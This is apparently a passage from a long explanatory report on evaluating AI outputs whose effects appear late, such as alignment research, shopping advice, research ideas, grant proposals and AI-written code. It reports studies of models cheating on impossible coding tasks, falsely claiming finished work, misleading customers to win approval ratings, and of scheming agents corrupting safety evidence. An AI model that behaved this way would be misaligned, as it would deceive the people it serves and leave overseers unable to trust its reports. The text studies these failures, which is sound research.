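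The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about how far to trust expert intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. Stable patterns must connect what the expert sees with what happens later, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those patterns through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Firefighters and nurses often work under such conditions, but people who forecast political events many years ahead do not. Experts' confidence doesn't show whether these conditions are met, because people can feel as sure of a worthless intuition as of a sound one.

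A programmer may get feedback from tests fifty times a day. An adviser who works on one pension reform a year needs 25 years to see how the first five look after two decades, and sees no such outcomes for the first 20. If only those outcomes count as experience, the adviser's experience during those 20 years is zero and the cost of verification in the formula is infinite. The adviser will still have learned a lot about drafting and about which clauses end up in court. Kahneman and Klein warned that professionals can be expert in some parts of their work and not in others, without knowing where the boundary lies.

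Studying past cases can replace some of the waiting. Pension reforms from the 1990s are more than twenty years old, so an adviser can learn from how forty of them turned out. Those outcomes are more useful the more closely the new reform resembles the old ones. An institution designed by AI for an economy full of AI may not closely resemble any of them.

### Convincing research without sabotage

AI safety researchers face this problem in their own work. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and one popular plan is to have AI agents do more and more of it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that the plan could mislead people disastrously even if no AI system tries to sabotage it.

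In the plan, people begin with agents that aren't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). These agents help gather evidence about the next, more capable generation. People and agents then combine the evidence to estimate the probability that the new agents aren't scheming. If the estimate is good enough, people deploy the new agents, which help assess the generation after them. Bowkis and colleagues worry that an estimate could look convincing but be wrong.

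Much of the research consists of fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which competent experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. Anyone can see whether a picture shows a bus, even though the exact criteria are hard to define. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement about them is systematically flawed. For example, researchers can't safely give a powerful AI the opportunity to do serious harm to find out whether it would. They have to experiment on weaker models or in artificial settings, then judge how much the results reveal about the powerful one.

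People also make mistakes on such tasks, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why AI agents' mistakes would be harder to catch. Training on human approval leaves mostly the errors that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make and no reviewer would think to look for. For instance, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, revealing to the model that it is being tested. Agents can also produce far more research than people have time to read, and the solution for a very advanced AI might rest on arguments that people can't follow.

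Combining findings that are each correct can also mislead people. Suppose ten studies find no scheming, and each had a one in two chance of missing it if it was there. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten would miss it is 1 in 1,024. But suppose they all rely on the same theory of how AI models behave, and none can detect scheming if that theory is false. If there is a one in ten chance that it is false, the chance that all ten miss scheming is at least one in ten, about a hundred times higher. AI agents are especially likely to share such assumptions because many of them may be copies of one model or have learned from the same data. People might not know that the studies share an assumption, let alone how likely it is to be false.

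Scientists usually recover from mistaken beliefs by trying again. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to give it up. The mistake did little harm in the meantime. But an overconfident safety estimate could lead people to deploy a dangerous AI before anyone found the error, and they might not get a second attempt.

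Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how often reviewed AI research is wrong, but some parts of their argument have direct support. They point to AI-written mathematical proofs that were convincing but false, and to models that oversold unfinished work. They also cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such tasks 29 percent of the time. Both models date from early 2026, and Bowkis and colleagues say that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily. Their claim that errors will gather where reviewers miss them is harder to test, because researchers would have to find the errors that reviewers missed.

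The argument applies only partly to other slow outputs. A pension law involves many fuzzy judgements, and reviewers' blind spots matter there too. But a country usually survives a bad pension law and can amend it, even if doing so is slow and expensive. The lack of a safe second attempt, which makes the argument so alarming for advanced AI, is much less common in ordinary policy.

### What experiments and proofs can settle

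The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a more hopeful account of the same plan a year before Bowkis and colleagues. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. For some work, they only need to check whether a number has improved, such as how well a model predicts text. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, they check whether an experiment was sound, whether a hypothesis fits the data, or whether the mathematics is correct. These questions are fuzzier, but scientists have a good record of answering them. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can only think and argue, and their record is much weaker.

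Carlsmith considers much of alignment research normal science. Researchers can watch a model's behaviour, inspect its internals, change it and rerun experiments at computer speed. Carlsmith therefore expects people to be able to judge much of what AI agents produce, and to use it to improve their methods for judging the rest. For example, physicists who don't know string theory could try to reproduce recent results in that field with the help of an AI that wasn't trained on those results. If they succeed, their method lets people get reliable answers from an AI in a field they can't judge themselves. Researchers could also plant mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which methods help people find them.

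People can evaluate the process behind an output as well as the output itself. A reader who can't follow a string theory textbook can still ask who wrote it and whether other physicists reviewed it. For AI, this means asking how a model's behaviour carries over from tasks people can judge to tasks they can't. Carlsmith suggests training a model on physics problems at one level of difficulty and testing it on the next. Good results would be some evidence of how it will do on a third level, where nobody can mark the answers.

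The same approach could apply to time. An AI system that forecasts the effects of old policies well after one year and after five may deserve some trust in its forecasts for twenty years, as long as it had no access to the outcomes. Going from five years to twenty is still an extrapolation. If contractors begin to replace staff only in the eighth year, a good record at five years is little evidence that the system would predict it. More generally, Bowkis and colleagues argue that people can't directly measure whether a skill carries over to a task if they can't evaluate performance on that task. They accept that a good theory of how models generalise would solve the problem, but nobody has one yet.

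Carlsmith concedes that even when conceptual research has a factual answer, such as what will happen in the future, people don't have that answer when they need to evaluate the work. Anyone reviewing an institutional design or a long-term policy faces the same problem. Carlsmith counts some political debate as conceptual research and notes that economists often can't run controlled experiments. One proposed remedy is to build simulated societies and see whether people can learn to judge forecasts about them. The findings would apply to real societies only to the extent that the simulations resemble them, and long simulated tests of software have the same limit.

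Carlsmith's case is therefore strongest for outputs that people can test by experiment or formal proof. An AI-designed battery or a proof that a program meets its specification may be very hard to produce, but people can judge either one well. Even then, Carlsmith thinks failure is "unfortunately plausible". Scheming AI systems could hold back good work or corrupt the evidence about how they generalise, and people might not put in enough time and money.

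### Smaller steps and better reviewers

A long project may be easier to judge if people divide it up. For example, they could ask an AI system for one part of a pension reform at a time and check each part before requesting the next. Researchers in scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise AI, have proposed several ways of splitting a hard question into easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting is useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole. Some parts will still need difficult judgement, and people have to combine the answers without mistaking related evidence for independent evidence.

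In the pension reform, a reviewer given only the annex on credits would probably have noticed that the two kinds of credit grow at different rates. Splitting the review would not have exposed the problem with the default fund. The rule that puts savers in the fund and the fund's choice of shares are each sensible, and a reviewer who looks at one part at a time may be less likely to think of what the two could do together in a crash.

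People can also adopt a project in stages and look at the results of each stage before they approve the next. They get this feedback only by using the output, so inspection protects them no better in the first stage than it did before. Staging helps if the harm appears within a stage and people can still reverse it. If the harm takes fifteen years of savings to build up, the early stages will look fine, which will encourage people to continue.

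Frequent approval also takes a lot of human time. In the discussion of the Arbital article, one participant argued that an AI system that needs a person for every medium-term or long-term decision would soon become impractical. People would need advice from other AI systems to make those decisions, those systems would also need people to make decisions for them, and the effort could grow exponentially. Another thought the extra safety was well worth having, because carrying out a limited instruction with few side effects might be much easier for an AI than working out what people would want in the long run. They were discussing AI far more capable than today's, but a parliament that had to approve every step of every AI-drafted law would run short of time for the same reason.

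The simplest defence of review is that it removes latent flaws, and AI can help reviewers find them. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike explains that people struggle to find all the bugs in a large program, but can much more easily judge whether something is a bug once a second model has pointed to it. This would also work for the rule on child-rearing credits. Once an AI reviewer had pointed to the annex, a civil servant with a spreadsheet could confirm the 26 percent gap in ten minutes. Because the law affects millions of people, that check would be worthwhile even if review missed every other fault.

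Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI can create false confidence, because both systems may have the same blind spots. A reviewing model trained on the same data as the drafting model might pass over the annex for the same reason the drafting model wrote it that way. Using models from different developers should help, although they too may have been trained on much of the same text.

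Leike's method depends on people being able to confirm what the AI points out. An AI reviewer's warning about the contractors would still be a forecast, which people could not confirm by checking a spreadsheet. If the AI produced dozens of such warnings, acting on all of them could leave little of the reform intact.

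## Experiments that rate AI advice and research ideas before and after the outcome

If people could foresee how advice will turn out, they would rate it about the same before and after the outcome. To check this, researchers have collected foresight feedback, which raters give before anyone knows the consequences, and hindsight feedback, which raters give after seeing real or simulated consequences. They have studied shopping advice, where the consequences appear within minutes, and research ideas, where they take months.

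### Shopping advice before and after the purchase

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an online shop in which a customer chooses among three products with a chatbot's help. The chatbot has a table of each product's price and eight features. The customer needs one of those features but sees at most the prices.

Companies often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters say which of two conversations they prefer and training makes the chatbot produce more of what they liked. Liang and colleagues replaced the raters with a larger language model that played a customer, and collected 11,000 comparisons. In one version, the simulated customer compared the conversations as soon as they ended. In the other, the customer first decided what to buy, and a language model simulated the result before the customer judged the conversations.

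Liang and colleagues measured the customer's actual outcome with a utility score. The score is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks the required feature. Otherwise it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price the customer paid.

One customer, for example, needed a television with 8K resolution. Options A and C had it and cost 1,860 and 1,438 dollars, respectively. Option B cost 1,010 dollars, but the table didn't give its resolution. Buying C scores 1, buying A scores 1,438/1,860 = 0.77, and buying B scores −1 if it lacks 8K. The customer chose B after a chatbot trained on foresight feedback described it as the cheapest 8K television of the three. A chatbot trained on hindsight feedback recommended C.

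| | Trained on foresight feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated customers: rating (−1 to 1) | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Simulated customers: utility | −0.71 | 0.18 |
| People: rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People: rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| People: utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| People: regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

As training on foresight feedback continued, ratings rose almost to the maximum while average utility fell to −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase has a negative score, so at least 71 percent of the simulated customers bought something without the feature they needed. If no customer had bought anything, the average would have been 0. With hindsight feedback, ratings and utility rose together. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern when the chatbots recommended restaurants and online courses.

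They then tested two chatbots, built on a slightly newer model, on 200 people. Each person went through one of ten shopping scenarios, with ten people per chatbot in each scenario. Participants rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the service again, and said whether they would keep or return the product.

Before the outcome, the two chatbots' ratings differed by only 0.05 points out of 5. End-of-chat ratings would have given a shop no reason to prefer either chatbot, though one left nearly three times as many people with regrets as the other. Among people who used the foresight-trained chatbot, Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between the first rating and utility.

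The participants spent about five minutes on the task, read prepared answers and spent none of their own money, so real shoppers might be more careful. The faults in the advice were also latent flaws, since anyone with the product table could have spotted the false claim about the television before the customer bought it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well people foresee distant events. It does show that training on approval can produce many errors that raters lack the information to notice, even when that information would make the errors easy to find.

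### When a simulated outcome helps

Simulated outcomes help even though they can be wrong too. A chatbot can raise its foresight rating by making the customer too hopeful, but it can't bias the simulator this way because the simulator's input doesn't include the conversation. The simulator's errors therefore don't reward the chatbot for lying.

Suppose the simulator gets one purchase in five wrong at random. Honest advice that leads to a suitable product will look good 80 percent of the time, and a lie that leads to an unsuitable one will look good 20 percent. Training still favours honesty, though it may need more examples. Liang and colleagues tested a weaker simulator, using the chatbot's own underlying model, Llama 2, in place of one ten times as large. Utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 from foresight feedback.

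This works much less well when the mistakes aren't random. If the simulator assumes that every television has 8K resolution, a lie about option B will look good every time. An AI system that drafted the pension reform without considering contractors would probably also simulate a labour market in which employers kept their staff. Members of parliament who saw that simulated future might trust the draft more than if they had only read the text.

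Hindsight feedback can also miss better alternatives. In another of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A cost 950 dollars and option B cost 770, and both had the racks, but a chatbot trained on hindsight feedback described A as the only suitable choice. The customer bought A, which had the racks, and would never have learned from the outcome that B was 180 dollars cheaper. Liang and colleagues also trained chatbots with "oracle hindsight", which gives the rater full information, but nobody has full information about how pension laws would have worked in a country that didn't adopt them.

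A long delay creates a further difficulty, which Liang and colleagues' mathematics makes precise. They add up a person's results over time and give each period a weight γ, slightly below 1, relative to the one before. If a rater sees N periods after the first, the difference in value between two AI systems that the rater sees can be wrong by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (best result − worst result) / (1 − γ),

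where the best and worst results are those possible in a single period. Without the factor γᴺ⁺¹, this is the full range of possible differences, so γᴺ⁺¹ is the share of that range that could still be hidden. For a pension law with γ = 0.97 a year, five further years of results leave up to 83 percent of the range open, and twenty years leave up to 53 percent. A simulator can show a rater as many years as needed, as long as they resemble the real ones.

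Training can also lead an AI system toward proposals that a simulator misjudges. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an AI system to propose changes to how developers train language models. Testing every proposal would have taken more than a million hours on a graphics processor, so they had a current model, GPT-6 Sol, predict their results from 100 real experiments. Early in training, GPT-6 Sol picked the better of two proposals 72 percent of the time. By the end, it did so only 37 percent of the time, worse than chance.

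The simulator stayed the same, but training changed the proposals by rewarding whatever the simulator rated highly, including ideas it overrated. For instance, the simulator predicted that one change to a model family called NanoChat would clearly improve the models, when it made them worse. The share of NanoChat proposals that included this change rose from 30 to 79 percent. In another version, Lin and colleagues periodically carried out the highest-rated proposals and gave the simulator the real results. Its accuracy then stayed above 60 percent, and the share of proposals with the bad change fell to 8 percent.

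The correction required only 136 extra experiments over the whole training run, and each gave a result quickly. Someone who trained an AI system in a simulator to draft pension laws would have to wait decades for the equivalent correction.

### Research ideas before and after the experiments

Research ideas are harder to rate than televisions because no table contains the right answer. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) reports how raters judged ideas for research on language models before and after other researchers carried them out.

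Si and colleagues used ideas from human experts and from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In an earlier study, experts had scored these ideas from the proposals alone. Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers, let each one name preferred topics, and assigned each an idea at random from those topics. Nineteen got a human idea and 24 an AI idea, without knowing which. They had three months to carry out the idea and write a short paper on the results, and spent about 100 hours each on average. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

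| Mean score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

AI ideas scored higher than human ideas on all four measures before the experiments and lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every measure, so chance is unlikely to explain the larger drop. It is less clear that the AI ideas ended up worse, because the final difference between the groups was not significant. That difference becomes significant on most measures if each of the 181 reviews counts as separate evidence, but reviews of the same experiment aren't independent.

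The early scores also did little to identify which ideas would succeed. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect one. For effectiveness, the correlation between the scores before and after was 0.17 among AI ideas and 0.02 among human ideas. The experts' early effectiveness scores for human ideas were almost exactly right on average, but they hardly distinguished the good ideas from the bad. For excitement, the correlation among AI ideas was −0.32, so proposals rated more exciting tended to produce papers rated less exciting. These figures are rough because, with 24 ideas, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of 0.3 in either direction. The early scores may still be moderately informative.

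Si and colleagues compared the reviewers' comments to find out what had changed. People who read only a proposal often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that the idea would deserve publication if the experiments showed a significant improvement. After the experiments, reviewers could see whether the method had worked. They also noticed weaknesses that proposal readers had almost entirely overlooked, such as missing comparisons with existing methods, high computing requirements and results that might not apply elsewhere.

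Many of these were latent flaws. For example, a careful reader could have seen from a proposal that it compared the new method only with weak alternatives. One AI idea relied on a dataset that doesn't exist, which the researcher discovered when trying to use it. But even an expert who reads every line may have to run the experiment to find out whether a method works better than the alternatives.

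Some AI ideas also proposed more work than could be done in three months. Six of them called for people to judge the results, for example native speakers of several languages. The researchers carrying out the ideas could not change the core method of any of them, but they replaced these human judges with automatic scoring to save time and money. In at least one case, readers had liked the proposal partly because it used native speakers, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of them. When Si and colleagues left out all six ideas, the ratings of the AI ideas still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

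In the study, 100 hours of experiments revealed much that expert readers had missed. A three-month trial is itself a form of inspection before use, so the study doesn't show that such inspection fails. The result is encouraging for any output that people can first try on a small scale.

### Newer models and automatic experiments

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far behind today's best models, which may propose better ideas. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 90,000 proposals from six more recent models. The models had access to research published up to the end of 2025, and the study compared their proposals with human papers published in the same four fields in 2026. In a blind review, experts rated the AI proposals below the human papers. The gap was smallest for presentation and largest for expected success.

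In Si and colleagues' study, by contrast, readers had expected the AI ideas to work better. Readers in the newer study may have become more sceptical, but the comparison also put AI at a greater disadvantage. A published paper usually contains an idea that held up in its authors' experiments, because ideas that fail tend to go unpublished. Several of the six models were also small and cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5. Because nobody carried out the proposals, the experts' ratings were again foresight feedback.

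AI systems can now run many of the experiments, which makes it much easier to judge ideas by their results. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 propose ideas, write the code and learn from the results over ten rounds. One task was to train a small model to solve mathematics problems. The standard method reached 48.0 percent accuracy, while the best AI idea reached 69.4 percent, just ahead of the best student on a Stanford graduate course. On a second task, the best AI idea cut the time needed to train a small language model from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the human record was 2.1 minutes.

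Most of the ideas performed much worse. On the mathematics task, GPT-5's ideas averaged about 45 percent accuracy, worse than the standard method. The search succeeded because each model could try 500 ideas on this task and build on the ones that worked.

Even real results can mislead if the measurement has a loophole. The second task scored models on how well they predicted text, and during development some AI-written changes gave a model access to the words it was supposed to predict. Si, Yang and their colleagues had to change the test to prevent this. They also warn that ideas which help a small model may not help a large one.

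Other researchers have tried to improve the forecasts, so that fewer ideas need testing. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 human experts and a specially trained AI system which of two ideas had performed better. On research about language, the AI system was right 64.4 percent of the time, far more often than the experts. On unpublished ideas, some of them AI-generated, it was right 63.6 percent of the time. That would help researchers decide what to test first, though the system would still choose the worse idea more than a third of the time. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes small models that, after training, matched or beat leading ones at such comparisons. It does not establish how much these models help researchers decide what to work on.

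Past results improve the forecasts. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 predict how much various changes would improve an AI system. The correlation between its ranking of the changes and the true ranking averaged 0.51 without records of earlier experiments and 0.77 with records from the same setting. Records from other settings also helped, but less.

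Such records can mislead when past settings differ from the new one in relevant ways. In one case, a simple statistical method predicted that a new variant of a training technique would help, because similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere. But the system being modified already used that technique, and the variant made the system worse. An adviser on pension laws may also have only a few dozen comparable reforms to draw on, far fewer than the 2,653 experiments available to Wang and colleagues.

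### What grant reviewers can predict

Human reviewers were choosing among research proposals long before AI could write them, and their record gives an idea of what to expect with AI proposals. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, asks panels of scientists to score each application. Economists have compared these scores with what the funded projects later produced.

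*Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) examined more than 130,000 grants from 1980 to 2008. Projects with better peer-review scores produced better results, even among applicants with similar publication records, institutions and career stages. Grants with scores one standard deviation worse had 15 percent fewer citations. According to Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*, a grant with a score ten points worse was 19 percent less likely to lead to a high-impact paper and 14 percent less likely to lead to a patent. The economist Lars Lefgren concluded that reviewers "do on average have a clue".

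A year later, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, keeping only the 102,740 grants that had scored in the best 20 percent. Within this group, the scores were poor predictors of which projects would be productive. *Research Funding*, an article in favour of awarding some grants by lottery, describes the predictions as barely better than chance. It also cites two smaller studies, of more than 400 and of 1,492 grants, that reached similar conclusions.

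The two findings are compatible. Suppose scores and later results both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.30 across all applications. Among the top-scoring fifth, the correlation would be only about 0.15, because those scores are close together while the results still vary nearly as much as they do across all applications. Reviewers may therefore be able to reject weak proposals but not rank strong ones. A funder that can afford only one application in ten has to make most of its difficult choices among the strong ones.

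AI could make this problem worse by giving every proposal a clear structure and a plausible plan, which would remove some of the signs reviewers now use to recognise weak work. Zhong and colleagues found that AI proposals come closest to human papers in presentation, which suggests that this may already be happening.

The grant studies can't show what most rejected projects would have found, because an NIH panel's scores help decide which projects get money. Si and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning ideas at random within each topic, including ideas that readers had disliked. But the NIH data cover nearly three decades, so economists could count citations and patents that took years to appear. Si and colleagues had only the opinions of reviewers who had just read a short paper.

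### From a three-month project to a ten-year agenda

When reviewers gave those final opinions, they could see whether a method had beaten its rivals, but they still had to guess whether anyone would use it five years later. Si and colleagues also limited the ideas to new ways of prompting language models, partly because a researcher could test one in three months. A ten-year research agenda contains many projects that depend on one another, and some of its most important results may come from questions that nobody had thought of at the start.

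Researchers also revise their ideas as they work. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) reconstructed eight projects and found that a particular experimental result or paper had led to the decisive change in each one. They also ran a blind test in which a judge read only the text of 26 pairs of ideas. Each pair contained the version that researchers had carried out and a rewritten version that nobody had tested. The judge preferred the untested version in ten pairs.

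The chance to revise ideas along the way could make a ten-year agenda either safer or riskier than a three-month project. Si and colleagues did not let researchers change an idea's core method, so an AI idea that failed in their study might have succeeded after a year of improvements. But early results can mislead, as in any staged project, because an agenda may produce steady small successes that never lead to a larger one.

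Judging ideas by quick results can also narrow what researchers try. When Si, Yang and their colleagues trained a model directly on the outcomes of its experiments, its average idea improved but its best ideas didn't. Versions of two simple, reliable changes made up 51 of the 128 ideas in a round at the start and 119 by the end. Each idea looked reasonable by itself, so a reviewer who saw them one at a time would have found nothing wrong. If many laboratories took their agendas from a model trained like this, they could all neglect the same promising questions.

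An experiment on whole agendas would take far more labor than one on single projects. The 43 projects took about 4,400 hours in total, a little over two years of full-time work for one person. Having 43 teams of five researchers each follow an agenda for ten years would take 2,150 person-years. The results would arrive in the late 2030s, long after developers had replaced the AI models that produced the ideas.

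## Experiments in which AI-written code is later extended

Software is easier to study than a research agenda because researchers can immediately ask another developer or AI system to change a new program. People may have to wait ten years to learn how a research agenda turns out.

### Two programs that pass the same tests

Suppose an online shop needs to calculate a 20 percent sales tax on ten kinds of page. One program does this in a single function that all ten pages call. Another repeats the calculation on every page, with the rate written in as 0.20. Both programs give the same price for every order, so no test of their current behaviour can distinguish them.

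Then the government raises the tax to 22 percent. A developer edits one line in the first program but has to find and edit ten in the second. If the developer has a 2 percent chance of overlooking each of the ten lines, the chance that the shop keeps charging the old rate somewhere is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent.

The first program is more maintainable, meaning developers can correct, improve or adapt it with less effort and fewer mistakes. The repeated calculation in the second program is technical debt, though it may have saved someone an hour at the start.

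Anyone who reads the second program can see the repetition. Other visible signs of trouble include very long functions, conditions nested inside other conditions, misleading names and parts that no test covers. Developers call such signs "code smells", and software can count many of them. But a reader can't tell how much extra work they will cause later. If the tax rate never changes, the repetition does no harm. If a new law changes the rate for refunds only, the second program may even be easier to change.

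### One hand-over between developers

In *Echoes of AI* (2025), Borg, Hewett and colleagues tested whether code written with AI is harder for the next person to change. They had published their hypotheses, measures and planned analysis the year before, in *Does Co-Development with AI Assistants Lead to More Maintainable Code?* (2024), so they couldn't choose a favourable analysis after seeing the results.

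In the first phase, developers extended the search function of a recipe website, a Java program of about 2,500 lines. Those who regularly used AI assistants and liked them worked with one, and the others worked without. In the second phase, new developers received one of these solutions at random and extended the search again, all without AI. Altogether, 151 people finished a task, 95 percent of them professional developers. The 75 who finished the second phase produced these results:

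| Second phase | Code written with AI (40 developers) | Code written without AI (35 developers) | Difference (95 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median completion time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | −37 (−90 to +38) |
| Mean CodeHealth (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 | +0.05 (−0.03 to +0.12) |
| Median share of code that tests cover | 70% | 70% | 0 (−1 to +1 points) |
| Mean self-rated productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 | −0.1 (−0.4 to +0.1) |

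CodeHealth is a score from CodeScene, the company where Borg works, and it falls with every code smell that CodeScene's software detects. None of the four differences was statistically significant. The interval for completion time is wide enough to include both a large benefit from AI and considerable harm.

A second, Bayesian analysis combined the data with different starting assumptions, concentrating on code by habitual AI users. The probability that their use of AI had made the next developer faster was 76 percent under a neutral assumption but below 40 percent under a pessimistic one, so the data don't settle the question. For CodeHealth, the analysis found a small advantage for AI of 0.10 points (interval 0.02 to 0.19), which held under every starting assumption.

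Borg and colleagues had planned for 128 developers in the second phase, which would have given them an 80 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. They had 75, which gave them a 57 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17 percent chance of detecting a small one. The times were also imprecise. About half of all participants took breaks, so many of the times are participants' own estimates to the nearest half-hour.

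The study randomly assigned code to the developers who extended it, but it did not randomly assign who used AI to write that code. The developers who used AI in the first phase included more Java beginners and fewer experts than those who did not. Their code was still no harder to extend, which makes the result slightly more encouraging for AI.

The two groups also differed in ways the similar averages don't show. In the second phase, 55 percent of the developers working with AI-assisted code made an already complicated function worse, often by adding one more branch, compared with 31 percent of the others. But they also simplified such functions away more often, in 20 percent of cases compared with 9 percent.

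Most people finished the task in a few hours, which is long enough to reveal badly confusing code but too short to reveal technical debt that builds up slowly. If each round of AI-assisted work made the next change 5 percent slower, the second developer would lose nine minutes on a three-hour task, far too little for this trial to detect. If those delays compounded over 20 rounds, the same task would take 1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65 times as long, or about eight hours.

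The tools are also out of date. The trial took place mostly in late 2024, when the most common assistants were GitHub Copilot, which suggests the next lines of code, and ChatGPT. No participant handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. The two who came closest earned the highest CodeHealth scores of the first phase, 9.12 and 8.88, but they added 3,094 and 10,788 lines to a 2,500-line program. Much of the larger addition was comments, tests and a ready-made library. Borg and colleagues point out that a larger program takes more effort to maintain even when each part is easy to read.

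### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studied how coding agents, AI systems that write, run and edit programs by themselves, extend their own code over many rounds. The benchmark has 36 problems, each divided into three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints. At each one, the agent receives a new specification and the code it wrote before. It cannot see the earlier conversation or the tests, and it gets no hint of what comes next.

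In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for text. Over four more checkpoints, it has to add support for two more languages, then a way to search for patterns in the structure of code, then automatic corrections, and finally support for another three languages. An agent that assumes Python throughout its first version will have to rewrite much of it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth.

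Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of decline. The first, structural erosion, is the concentration of a program's complexity in functions that are already complicated. They start from cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function and rises with every "if" and every loop. Each function then has a mass of

CC × √(lines of code),

and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a CC above 10. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a CC of 20, and ten functions of 25 lines with a CC of 4. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 20 each, so erosion is 200/400, or 0.5.

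The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns, such as rebuilding a list one item at a time when a single command would do.

Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77 percent of runs and verbosity in 75.5 percent. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a main function of 38 lines with a cyclomatic complexity (CC) of 13. By the eighth and last checkpoint, the function had 240 lines and a CC of 92, which raised its mass from about 80 to 1,425. It read seven settings from the command line, and the agent had repeated the same pair of branches for each one. This is the same kind of duplication as in the online shop's tax calculation, and a reader would notice it at once.

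For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python projects, sampling up to 30 versions from each project's history.

| | Human projects | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Mean erosion | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Mean verbosity | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Erosion rose over time | 53% | 77% |
| Verbosity rose over time | 68% | 75.5% |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.005 | 0.026 |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.002 | 0.014 |

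Human code also tends to get worse, but more slowly. The last two rows are the hardest to interpret because a step means a checkpoint for the agents but the gap between two sampled versions for the human projects, and nobody knows how much work each involves. The human sample also includes only projects that people kept maintaining, so it leaves out those that developers abandoned because the code had become unmanageable.

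A high score also does not prove that a program has problems. The popular AI library Transformers has a verbosity of 0.45, about the same as the agents' code, because it contains a separate implementation for each family of models. In the agents' code, erosion had almost no correlation with the share of tests passed at the next checkpoint (−0.02) and only a weak one with the cost of that checkpoint (0.17). The number of lines correlated more strongly with both (−0.21 and 0.50).

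Prompting agents for better design made their code cleaner but did not help it pass more tests. One prompt told agents to avoid oversized functions, needless checks and similar faults. With GPT-5.5, it reduced average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average, and verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. But the share of checkpoints at which the code passed every test fell from 14.8 to 9.2 percent. Another prompt, which told agents to plan first, had similar effects. With these prompts, the agents mostly started from cleaner code, which then declined at about the same rate as it did without them.

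Newer models have improved only a little on this benchmark. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best result on the *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard of Snorkel AI, a company that supports the project. Its code passed every test, including those from earlier checkpoints, at 32 of the 196 checkpoints, compared with 29 for GPT-5.5. This standard is strict because one early mistake can cause failures at every later checkpoint. GPT-6 Astra passed the basic tests at 136 checkpoints. Its code scored 0.16 for verbosity, lower than the average human project, and 0.56 for erosion, which was higher than the human average.

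Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 passed every test at 13 to 14 percent of checkpoints. When Opus 5.5 worked with more effort, its erosion fell from 0.70 to 0.50, but it solved slightly fewer checkpoints and the cost per checkpoint rose from $0.99 to $4.17. Snorkel AI had not yet listed GPT-6.2 Astra or Fable 5.2. It publishes averages over whole runs, so nobody can tell from them whether the newer models' code still declines as fast from one checkpoint to the next.

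### Bad code or harder tasks

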